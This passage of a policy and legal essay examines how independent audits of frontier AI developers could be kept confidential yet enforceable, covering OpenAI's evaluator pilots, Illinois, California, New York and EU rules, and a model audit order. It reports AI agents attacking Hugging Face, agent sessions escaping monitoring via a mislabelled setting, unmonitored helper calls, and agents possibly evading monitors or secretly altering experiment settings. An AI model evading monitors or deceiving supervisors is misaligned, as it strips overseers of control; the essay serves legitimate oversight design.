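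Transluce's staff will see selected internal evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. A company could select the evaluations that make it look better. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers will trust the report less if OpenAI refuses nearly all the requests, which gives OpenAI a reason to grant more of them.

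OpenAI can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. If OpenAI and Transluce disagree about redactions or access, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go to the committee directly. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings.

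A larger restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses internally but has not released, though it will test at least one. Embedded assessments exist to examine such models, since the Hugging Face incident happened before release. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its supervisors, the committee would know, but Transluce couldn't tell the public. The committee's members are supposed to be independent of OpenAI's management and may well act on such a finding, but unlike a judge, they belong to the organisation under inspection.

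### When an employee says something important

An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing information that rests on what an employee said in conversation, unless OpenAI formally confirms it (a step called attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

If an engineer tells an assessor that a team dropped a safety test after a model failed it, the assessor can either ask OpenAI to attest to this or search the logs for the test. If OpenAI refuses and the assessor finds nothing in the logs, the report can mention the refusal but not the test.

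The rule has a reasonable purpose. Employees repeat rumours and misremember dates, and a company shouldn't have to answer in public for everything they say. But a witness in a lawsuit can testify to what they saw without their employer's agreement. Attestation also doesn't guarantee that a statement is true, as MI5's false evidence in the BBC case showed.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches an assessor, the assessor must tell OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. An employee with bad news about their own team therefore has to assume the company will find out who raised it.

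Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

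### "One part of one model's training"

The first public dispute came within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was limiting the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). In its announcement, OpenAI had offered Apollo selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers.

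Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence decisions while talks were ongoing. In a memo, Nightingale sided with Apollo and judged the access insufficient to assess the claims in its scope.

The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. OpenAI had described Apollo's work as having two stages, and Chen's word "initial" suggests he meant only the start. But access to one part of one model's training could at best help with Apollo's first claim, about what training encouraged, and would reveal very little about how models behaved when OpenAI's staff used them. Much depends on whether the agreement specifies when OpenAI must widen access or leaves that decision to the company.

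In the New York copyright cases, the news publishers could take this sort of dispute to Judge Wang, while Apollo had to make its case on social media. Public pressure can work if a company cares about its reputation, but it uses up goodwill that the evaluator needs for the rest of the project.

### Compared with a protective order

The protective order in this table is the California form for patent cases. The breach terms for the two AI companies are those that ordinarily apply when someone breaks a confidentiality contract.

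| | Protective order | OpenAI's pilots, November 2026 | Anthropic and METR, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates material as secret? | The holder, page by page | OpenAI, by requesting redactions; in Transluce's pilot, all results on internal-only models stay unpublished | Anthropic, which may redact any non-public information |
| Who can challenge that? | The other side | The assessor, up to the board's safety committee in Transluce's pilot | METR can tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on them |
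| Who decides? | A judge, with the burden on the holder | OpenAI's executives or the committee | Anthropic |
| What compels production? | Discovery rules and court orders | The contract; OpenAI rules on Transluce's requests for more | The contract and Anthropic's public pledge |
| What follows a breach? | Contempt, fines, or losing part of the case | A lawsuit over the contract; loss of access | The same |
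| Who sees the full report? | Outside lawyers, experts and the court | In Transluce's pilot, OpenAI and the committee | Anthropic and METR, at least |

As the breach row shows, the companies have stronger remedies than the assessors. If an assessor leaks a secret, the company can sue and end the assessor's access. If the company withholds something it promised, the assessor could in theory sue too, but a non-profit that relies on invitations from companies is unlikely to do so. In practice its remedy is to tell the public, which is why Apollo calls its right to explain its working conditions an essential part of the pilot.

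Readers need those explanations in a form they can compare. Transluce plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. It has already announced several relevant facts: it takes no money from OpenAI, OpenAI approves its staff, and it can't publish results from internal models. If several evaluators documented their conditions the same way, readers could easily see when one company had refused what another allowed.

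The terms also fall short of what some researchers recommend. GovAI's September 2026 paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls for continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear routes for escalation. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce has a clear route for escalation but lasts only six weeks. Apollo's two reports in four months would meet the quarterly standard if someone continued the work.

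These contracts can, however, let evaluators publish findings, whereas a protective order lets an expert use what they learn only in the lawsuit. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's progress a week after its assessment ended. The details of Nathaniel Adams's findings about New York's DNA program stayed confidential until a judge lifted the protective order.

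## Who could order an AI audit and enforce its secrecy without a lawsuit?

A judge can issue a protective order only in a pending case, and only a court can punish someone for contempt. An AI auditor is usually bound to secrecy only by a contract. If the auditor leaks a secret, the company can sue for damages or ask a court for an injunction ordering the auditor to stop.

A confidential audit needs someone who can make the company open its files and someone who can punish an inspector who leaks their contents. Four kinds of authority could do one or both.

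| Source of authority | Power over a reluctant company | Power over an inspector who leaks | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with an agreed arbitrator | Only what the company has accepted | Damages, or an order that a court can later enforce | Audit contracts exist, but disputes in OpenAI's best-documented pilot go to its own overseers |
| Statute requiring audits | Fines | Whatever the statute provides | Illinois, from 2028; no penalties for auditors |
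| Regulator that issues its own protective orders | Fines and binding demands | Exclusion from later cases, and other penalties | Partly in place in the EU |
| Overseer of auditors | None, unless another law requires the audit | Fines and loss of the right to audit | Early steps in California and Virginia |

### An arbitrator in place of a judge

A company and its auditor can agree in advance that a private arbitrator will settle their disputes. They could choose a retired judge, assisted by a technical adviser, to do much of what a special master does. If the company refused to hand over the records of an abandoned safety test, the arbitrator could read them privately and decide within days whether the auditor needs them.

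An arbitrator can't jail or fine anyone for contempt. But under the Federal Arbitration Act, the winning side can ask a court to confirm the arbitrator's decision. The court must normally do so unless there was a serious defect such as fraud or bias. A confirmed decision has the force of a court judgment, and a judge can punish anyone bound by it who disobeys. The parties have to go to court only if someone ignores the arbitrator.

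The agreement binds only the people who accept it, so every inspector should sign it personally. It should also avoid arbitrary fines, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a fixed sum meant to punish a breach rather than estimate the loss. That rule could have made the $1 million penalty that TrueAllele's maker wanted unenforceable.

The larger weakness is that no company has to sign an agreement. A big customer could change that by refusing to buy from developers that haven't been audited, much as California did with voting machines. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, with the strictest terms for uses such as health and defence.

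### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies.

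The Illinois act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company may restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the removal of materials, and require the auditor to work on its premises, much as in a secure review room.

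But the act has no equivalent of the judge who supervises such a room. If the company bans typed notes and the auditor thinks this makes the review impossible, nobody is assigned to settle the dispute. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to enforce the act. The auditor can mention the obstacle in the report, which must describe the audit's method and the information reviewed.

The penalties apply only to developers, so secrecy still depends on the confidentiality terms the company imposes and on ordinary trade-secret law. An auditor who leaked would face much the same consequences as one working under a private contract today.

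The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more, so for a company that cared only about money, skipping its first audit could cost about the same as having it done. The publicity would probably deter the company more than the fine.

The audit covers the company's compliance with the act's safety section. Most of that section concerns a safety framework that the company writes for itself, so a company could pass by following a weak one. The auditor must at least assess the company's internal controls, describe any material departures from the requirements and name everyone who worked on the audit.

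Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted report. Under the act, it also sends the redacted version to state officials. If they ask for access to the report, the company can still redact trade secrets and anything else the act protects. It must explain the character of each redaction as far as secrecy allows and keep the removed text for at least five years. Cooley (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies, describes the company as giving officials "the audit report", which is broader than the act's wording.

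A regulator that sees only the public version of a report can't easily check whether the redactions were justified. The act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. Requiring companies to submit the full report in confidence would have been simpler.

### California and New York require reports

The California Assembly's *SB 53*, a committee analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, describes a requirement for annual third-party audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The law that California enacted in September 2025 does not require these audits, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the California Legislature.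 The second change matters for audits because an outside evaluator who discovers a danger may be a contractor.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't require audits either. It closely resembles California's law. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states allow redactions on the same terms as Illinois.

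These duties could help an auditor even though they don't give auditors access. Both states prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who found that a published summary contradicted the company's logs would have evidence of a possible violation.

New York's financial regulator can also write new rules under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text of the act, which lets a new office within the regulator consider further reporting or publication requirements that would aid safety and transparency. That wording probably doesn't authorize compulsory audits, but it could plausibly support a rule that developers disclose the terms they give outside evaluators, including any veto over publication.

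### Brussels can ask for the weights

The EU has gone further than any American state. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model, and appoint independent experts to help, if that material is not enough to judge compliance or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 lets the Commission require safety measures, or have a model restricted or withdrawn.

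Detailed rules for evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), an access decision can cover the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and every level of access the company's own employees have. The decision can also specify how fast the system must run, which would prevent a company from technically complying while allowing too few queries for a useful test.

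The Commission may also require the company to turn off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Having a neutral custodian hold the logs would be safer than keeping no logs.

Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider the expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, unlike past employment under the California form. The company can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

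The regulation also contains something very close to a protective order. Once the Commission has sent a company its preliminary findings, the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can read the unredacted case file, which may include its rivals' secrets. The company must name these people in advance, and they can use the material only in those proceedings or related ones. They must also report any job they take with the company or a competitor during the investigation or the three years after it. The Commission can withhold a document if the harm to its owner from disclosure would outweigh the company's need for it.

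Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only strictly necessary data. Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish what an evaluation finds. The public might therefore learn little from even a very deep inspection unless the Commission chose to report on it.

EU fines for AI model providers can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum is $300 million, which is 300 times the maximum Illinois fine for a first violation.

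No American agency has the same combination of powers. The closest is probably the FTC, which can order companies to answer written questions and produce documents even if it doesn't suspect them of anything. In September 2025 it used this power on seven companies that offer AI companion chatbots. The FTC can't publish trade secrets, and a federal employee who leaks one can go to prison for up to a year. But a power to demand written reports is a poor basis for weeks of testing on a company's computers, and that criminal penalty generally doesn't apply to private auditors.

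To copy the International Trade Commission's system, Congress would have to give an agency power to demand access, choose who sees the material and punish those who misuse it. It would also have to let a company challenge a demand before complying. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotel guest records on the spot, because the law gave hotels no chance to seek a neutral review first. Trading firms objected on similar grounds to a proposal to make them hand over source code without a subpoena.

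### A promise with a deadline

The US government has so far preferred agreements with AI companies to regulation, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the September 2026 agreement, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

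In early December each company agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies should have minimum standards for those controls by the end of January 2027, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish.

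Under the accord, six companies could have auditors a year before Illinois requires audits. But a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31 for a narrow review of its paperwork. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave both terms undefined.

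The FTC might bring a claim for deceiving customers against a company that publicly promised an independent audit and never arranged one. The claim would be hard to win if the company had hired somebody to do an audit, because the promise was so vague.

### Who would watch the auditors?

The accounting profession had a similar problem. Arthur Andersen approved the books of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, and investors learned that auditors had been a poor check on the clients who paid them. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

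Accounting firms must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board before they can audit companies listed in the United States. The board sets standards, inspects samples of the firms' work, and can fine a firm or end its registration. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation.

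The board's secrecy rules would be worth copying. Documents it prepares or receives for an inspection are exempt from public-records requests, and litigants can't obtain them from the board. It publishes part of each inspection report but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. That gives the firm a strong reason to fix the problems, though its clients may not learn about a serious weakness in the meantime.

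An overseer's own staff can also leak confidential information. Staff who moved from the accounting board to KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, passed on confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG personnel used the lists to improve their files before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on training exams. An AI overseer would hold equally useful information, such as which tests it planned to repeat.

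The accounting board's inspection schedule would need adjusting for AI auditors. The board inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies every year, and other firms at least once every three years. No AI auditor will have 100 frontier developers as clients, so an AI overseer should probably inspect at least one audit of each major developer every year, whatever the auditor's size.

States have begun to build parts of this system. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California passed one law in 2026 to develop standards for AI auditors and another to create a public registry that auditors must be on to offer or conduct an AI audit. Virginia ordered a study of licensing. If California can remove an auditor from the registry for a leak, it will have a penalty similar to the bans the Trade Commission can impose on lawyers.

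Badly designed oversight could still leave the public worse off. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warns that it could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. The paper points to New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Illinois audit could fail in the same way if auditors checked only that a company had followed its own framework.

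### Would the government have to pay for the secret?

A company might argue that a compulsory audit takes its property without compensation. The pesticide case *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* gives that argument only weak support, because an auditor with a duty of confidence can read a trade secret without destroying it.

Requiring companies to disclose information is legally riskier when the government can publish it than when it must keep it confidential. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists if that might help public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit blocked the law as an unconstitutional taking. The lead opinion rejected the state's argument that the companies had accepted disclosure as a condition of selling cigarettes in the state.

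That argument worked against Monsanto for data submitted after October 1978, because the company knew the conditions when it sought permission to sell a pesticide. The U.S. Supreme Court later narrowed the argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, by holding that selling an ordinary product is not a special benefit from the government. A frontier model that might help someone make a weapon seems closer to a pesticide than to raisins, but no court has decided whether permission to sell such a model is a special benefit.

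The laws in Illinois, California and New York largely avoid the problem by letting companies redact trade secrets from what they publish. An audit law that did the same would be fairly safe. But the company would first decide what to redact, so the law should name someone who can overrule it when a redacted passage isn't a trade secret.

### Could a journalist request the audit report?

Once a government agency has a document, anyone can ask for it under public-records laws. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, asked the federal government how much money individual shops received from food stamps. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court let the government withhold the figures. The Court dropped the usual requirement, which most courts had applied since the 1970s, to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm.

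Business information now counts as confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private and the government promised to protect it. The Court left open whether the promise is necessary. An AI company could easily meet this test for unpublished safety evaluations. A federal agency that receives an audit report should therefore promise confidentiality in writing, which would give it a strong case for withholding the report.

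The rule may protect too much. A company that kept an embarrassing test result private for years, then gave it to an agency under a promise of confidentiality, could qualify for protection without showing that a competitor could use the result. An audit law should therefore require a public summary of findings instead of relying on records requests.

States have their own public-records laws, so all three AI acts contain exemptions from them. New York's exemption has a gap because it covers reports on the risks of internal use "pursuant to" section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A judge would probably treat this as a drafting error, but a requester could try to exploit it.

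Leaving documents with a private auditor offers further protection from public-records requests. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that research data held by a private group was not a government record, even though the government had paid for the research and could have asked for the data. But neither a public-records exemption nor private storage blocks a subpoena in a lawsuit.

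### Sharing a lawyer's memo

Companies worry about those lawsuits. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege in the audit. It also sees advantages, since an audit can find a weakness before a regulator does. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* reports that the audit duty remains contentious among some industry groups.

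Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the related work-product rule protects material prepared because of expected litigation. Safety test results that engineers produced before a release are usually covered by neither. A lawyer's memo about whether those results oblige the company to report an incident probably is privileged, and showing it to an outside auditor could waive that protection.

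In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), the government wanted tax analyses that Dow Chemical had shown to its accounting firm. The appeals court in Washington held that Dow had not lost work-product protection by sharing them, because the auditor was neither a likely opponent in court nor likely to pass them to one. It also told the trial judge to review a memo by the auditor in private and decide how much of it was protected. An AI auditor whose report goes to the Attorney General seems more likely to pass material to an opponent.

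Sharing with the government is riskier. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), a lawyer in a dispute over the rights to Superman gave privileged documents to federal prosecutors investigating their theft. The prosecutors had promised not to pass them to outsiders unless the law required it. The Ninth Circuit held that handing them over waived the privilege against everyone, including the lawyer's opponents, despite the promise.

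A judge in a pending federal case can order that sharing a document within the case won't waive its privilege in any other court. A private contract can't do this, because it binds only the people who sign it. Congress lets banks give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing protection against anyone else. An AI audit law could include the same rule, but it would have to explicitly cover private auditors, since the banking statute covers only government authorities.

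Until then, auditors should ask for test logs, and for legal memos only if they really need them. They should also be suspicious if a company starts running routine safety tests through its lawyers, which often fails to make the results privileged. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach. Lawyers had directed the work, but the court ordered disclosure because the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway.

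### Trade treaties and source code

Some trade agreements stop governments from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of selling its software. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement has such a clause, which also covers algorithms expressed in the code. The clause protects only companies from the other member countries, so it doesn't limit what the federal government or Illinois can ask of an American developer.

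A Canadian developer might invoke the clause against an audit law, but an exception lets a regulator or court require code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination if it guards against unauthorised disclosure. The exception fits a regulator with its own protective order better than it fits the Illinois model, in which a private auditor reviews every large developer each year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

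It is also unclear whether the clause covers model weights, which no programmer wrote. An auditor who tests a model on the company's own machines may not need the source code, which would avoid most of the dispute. In October 2023, the United States withdrew its support for similar source-code rules in talks at the World Trade Organization, partly to leave room to regulate technology companies at home.

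## What would a confidentiality order for one AI audit say?

Suppose a developer has an unreleased model that only its own staff use. The developer claims that its monitoring catches at least 99 percent of serious misbehaviour by AI agents running on the model, and that a person reviews every alert within an hour. Six inspectors have four months, or about 500 person-days, to test both claims. The team's size and schedule match those in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

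The order below is an illustration based on the precedents. No court, regulator or company has adopted it, and most of its numbers are invented. Anthropic pointed out in September 2026 that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The developer, the inspectors' employer and each inspector would sign the order as a contract that names a neutral arbitrator. A regulator with the power to issue protective orders could use much the same text.

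### The questions and the list

> Clause 1. The inspectors will test the developer's claim for all agents that run on the model inside the company. They will check whether the monitors cover all of the agents' activity, whether they flag serious misbehaviour, and whether staff act on the flags in time. The inspectors may spend up to 50 person-days on other dangers they notice. They may use what they learn only for this audit. Only the neutral can change the questions.

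The three checks come from GovAI. Apollo Research recommends building an assessment around a developer's specific safety claims, which gives the inspectors a question they can finish answering. An open remit to look for anything dangerous would be better at finding problems nobody has thought of, but the inspectors' needs would be harder to predict and easier to argue about. Reserving a tenth of the time for unexpected leads is a compromise between the two approaches.

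> Clause 2. Within 10 working days, the developer lists all relevant material, including anything it wants to withhold and why. A senior officer signs a statement that the list is complete. The inspectors may see each item unless the neutral accepts a specific reason for withholding it.

The list works like a *Vaughn* index. It should include incident reports, decision logs and records of computer use, all of which Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see. The developer can list routine logs by type and date, but should list tests and incident reports one by one.

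To check for gaps, the inspectors pick 300 agent sessions at random from the records of computer use and look for each in the monitoring logs. If they find all 300, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of sessions escape monitoring. GovAI recounts that METR found a way for sessions to escape when one of its employees spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026. Changing a single setting mislabelled an agent's traffic, so the monitors would probably miss it. Searching only the monitoring logs would not reveal sessions missing from them.

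In Transluce's pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant extra access, and Transluce can publish the refusals. Developers would accept this arrangement more readily than access by default, and it leaves security decisions to the people who know the systems. But the inspectors could finish the audit without seeing what they were refused, even if every refusal is documented. Under access by default, which GovAI recommends, the developer must explain each refusal while there is still time to overrule it.

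### Three tiers

Clause 3 sets different rules for the three materials.

| Material | What inspectors may do | Who has access | What may leave the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: internal safety evaluations, including monitoring records | Read and search them in full; question the staff who wrote them in private | All six inspectors | Notes and excerpts, after a check for secrets |
| Tier 2: training data | Run searches; examine training tasks that the inspectors pick at random | Three inspectors | Counts and rewritten examples |
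| Tier 3: model weights | Run, probe and retrain copies on the developer's machines, without opening or copying the weights file | Three inspectors | Test results |

The inspectors need training data because badly designed training tasks may have trained the model to evade monitors. According to GovAI, Apollo Research has argued that this kind of data is sensitive mainly in bulk, so a random sample reveals much of what an inspector needs at lower risk. The inspectors need the weights so that they can retrain a copy of the model to misbehave and see whether the monitors catch determined misbehavior.

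The order keeps the three access tiers and gives the lead inspector access to all of them. Developers could instead give every inspector the same employee-like access. This would be simpler and would keep inspectors from missing a problem because the evidence was split between two tiers, but it would double the number of people who could leak the most valuable secrets.

Labelling everything before the audit would waste weeks, so the order follows the Northern District of California's form. That form treats all material shown at an inspection as highly confidential until the other side picks what it wants copied. The developer therefore has to justify a label only when an inspector wants to take something out.

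### The inspectors

> Clause 4. Each inspector must disclose their employers and clients of the past five years. The developer then has five working days to object and must persuade the neutral to uphold the objection. Work for a rival disqualifies an inspector only if the work is current. Inspectors must report any job talks with an AI developer within two working days. For 12 months after their access ends, they may not work on model training for a rival or take any job with the developer they inspected.

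The length and breadth of the bar are both debatable. A two-year bar, like the optional patent bar in the California form, would protect the developer better because a training method can stay valuable that long. Requiring only disclosure would make recruitment easier, which matters because very few people can do this work. One year has a precedent in banking, where certain senior US examiners may not accept paid work from a bank for a year after supervising it. That rule protects the examiner's independence, so it supports the ban on joining the inspected developer more directly than the ban on working for a rival. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes a protocol on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

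### The room

> Clause 5. The inspectors work in a secure review room at the developer's offices, using its machines and the analysis tools they need. The developer provides $2 million of computing. The team may take out no more than 10 megabytes a day in total. Security staff may check exports for secrets, but a custodian chosen by the neutral keeps the record of the inspectors' tests.

The export limit follows from the arithmetic for a trillion-parameter model. The computing budget is a guess, but setting it too low could cripple the audit. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, their AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost roughly $400,000, according to GovAI.

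Goyal and colleagues point out that extra data or compute may make an important audit possible even when a company resists opening its model. The neutral may therefore order extra data or compute instead when the developer has a good reason to refuse a request.

As in *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*, the inspectors have to justify any export from tiers 2 and 3 that the developer challenges. For tier 1, the developer has to justify blocking an export, because the report will depend on those records.

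Some tests have to run on the live monitoring system, because a copy can't show how quickly staff respond. Live tests may set off false alarms, and GovAI suggests tagging the evaluators' traffic so the developer can filter them out. But if the staff could see the tags, they would know which alerts were tests. The order therefore gives the custodian the key to the tags, and the custodian reveals that an alert was a test once someone has acted on it or the hour has passed. Testing only a copy would be safer for the company's operations, but would leave half of its claim unchecked.

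### The neutral

> Clause 6. Both sides choose the neutral before the audit starts, and each pays half the fee in advance. The neutral may read anything in dispute, with help from a technical adviser. The neutral rules on access within three working days, on people within five and on redactions within ten. If a ruling on access to tier 1 or 2 is late, access begins without it, but access to weights does not begin until the neutral rules.

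If a dispute stopped all six inspectors from working, a three-day delay would lose 18 person-days, or under 4 percent of the audit. A judge who took a month, or 21 working days, would use up a quarter of it. The deadlines may produce some careless rulings. A careless ruling about a test record is tolerable, but one about weights could do irreversible harm, so the clause treats the two differently.

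The order has an outsider settle such disputes, much as a court uses a special master. Transluce's pilot leaves them to OpenAI's executives and oversight committee. This avoids showing secrets to another outsider, and the committee's members already have duties to the organisation and may be excellent judges of what is sensitive. The order still uses an outsider because the members would be ruling on criticism of an organisation they oversee.

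### Publication and urgent warnings

> Clause 7. The inspectors write the public report and decide its conclusions. The developer may propose redactions within five working days, but only to protect trade secrets, security, public safety, privacy, customers' information or legal privilege. The neutral settles disputes. In the report, the inspectors mark each redaction, describe what it removed and state whether it affects a conclusion. Redactions lapse after 12 months unless the developer justifies them again.

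Most of these grounds come from the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Amodei would also let developers redact commercially sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The order leaves out commercial sensitivity as a ground because almost any embarrassing number could affect sales.

The order could instead let the developer remove almost any non-public fact, a right that OpenAI had over METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face attack, according to GovAI. It could also require the developer's approval of the whole text, which METR (2026) accepted when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer with that much control may open more of its files. METR's four-company pilot, which allowed broad redactions and silent withdrawal, involved more direct access to non-public information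 than earlier evaluations had. If developers refuse to sign clause 7, a heavily redacted report may be the best available. There is much less reason to give them this control where the law requires them to admit inspectors.

The neutral needs to read the report with and without the proposed cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a precedent, because Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report for that review.

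The order requires the inspectors to publish the developer's name, the questions and the planned dates on the first day. The developer can still end the audit early, but it can't do so secretly.

> Clause 8. An inspector who finds an immediate danger of serious harm tells the developer's senior safety officer at once. If the danger remains after 24 hours, the inspectors tell the board's oversight committee. If it remains after 72 hours, they tell a government body that both sides named in advance. The inspectors may show the full evidence to the officer, the committee, and the government body. This order does not limit anyone's right to report wrongdoing.

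A day is sometimes enough to fix a problem. GovAI notes that Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left calls made by some agents' helpers unmonitored. GovAI would have reports stop at the board for now, since developers may not volunteer for audits that could end in a report to the government. The order goes further because the people in danger may be outside the company, as they were when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

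### Breach and expiry

> Clause 9. Anyone who learns of a leak tells the developer immediately and helps retrieve the material. The neutral can remove the person responsible. The inspectors' employer carries insurance and pays for proven losses up to the insured amount. The developer may not sue or punish inspectors for good-faith work within this order. If the developer disobeys a ruling on access, the report lists the affected part of its claim as unproven.

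Unlimited personal liability would make inspectors careful, but it would probably also deter them from taking the job. Insurance covers only part of the loss if someone steals the weights, so clause 5 relies on making the weights hard to remove.

> Clause 10. Each finding lists the model's fingerprint, the version of the monitors and the agents' permissions. A finding lapses when any of these changes, unless the developer reruns the inspectors' tests in the custodian's presence and gets similar results. Every finding lapses after six months, but the duty of secrecy continues.

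Developers change their monitoring constantly, so a finding might be out of date within days unless auditors can rerun the tests. GovAI prefers permanent inspectors because they can follow these changes and check whether repairs work. But such inspectors may grow close to the staff, and there may not be enough of them. A fixed audit is easier to staff and pay for, but reruns only partly fill the gaps it leaves, since the old tests won't reveal a new kind of failure.

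### The developer narrows the scope

In the third week, the developer offers only the agents that write ordinary software. It withholds the agents that run training experiments because their logs reveal its research methods. According to the list, the withheld agents account for 40 percent of sessions.

Clause 1 covers all agents, so the developer can't exclude these agents on its own. Clause 2 requires a specific reason, and the developer has a reasonable one. Under clause 6, the neutral decides within three working days that only the three inspectors cleared for tier 2 may read the research logs, with the experiments' settings masked. If the developer still refuses to share the logs, its claim counts as unproven for 40 percent of sessions under clause 9.

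Deciding which experiment settings to mask is difficult because an agent might misbehave by secretly changing them, and the mask would hide the change. The neutral and the technical adviser could compare 20 transcripts with and without the mask, then decide which settings the inspectors have to see.

### The developer wants to cut the evidence

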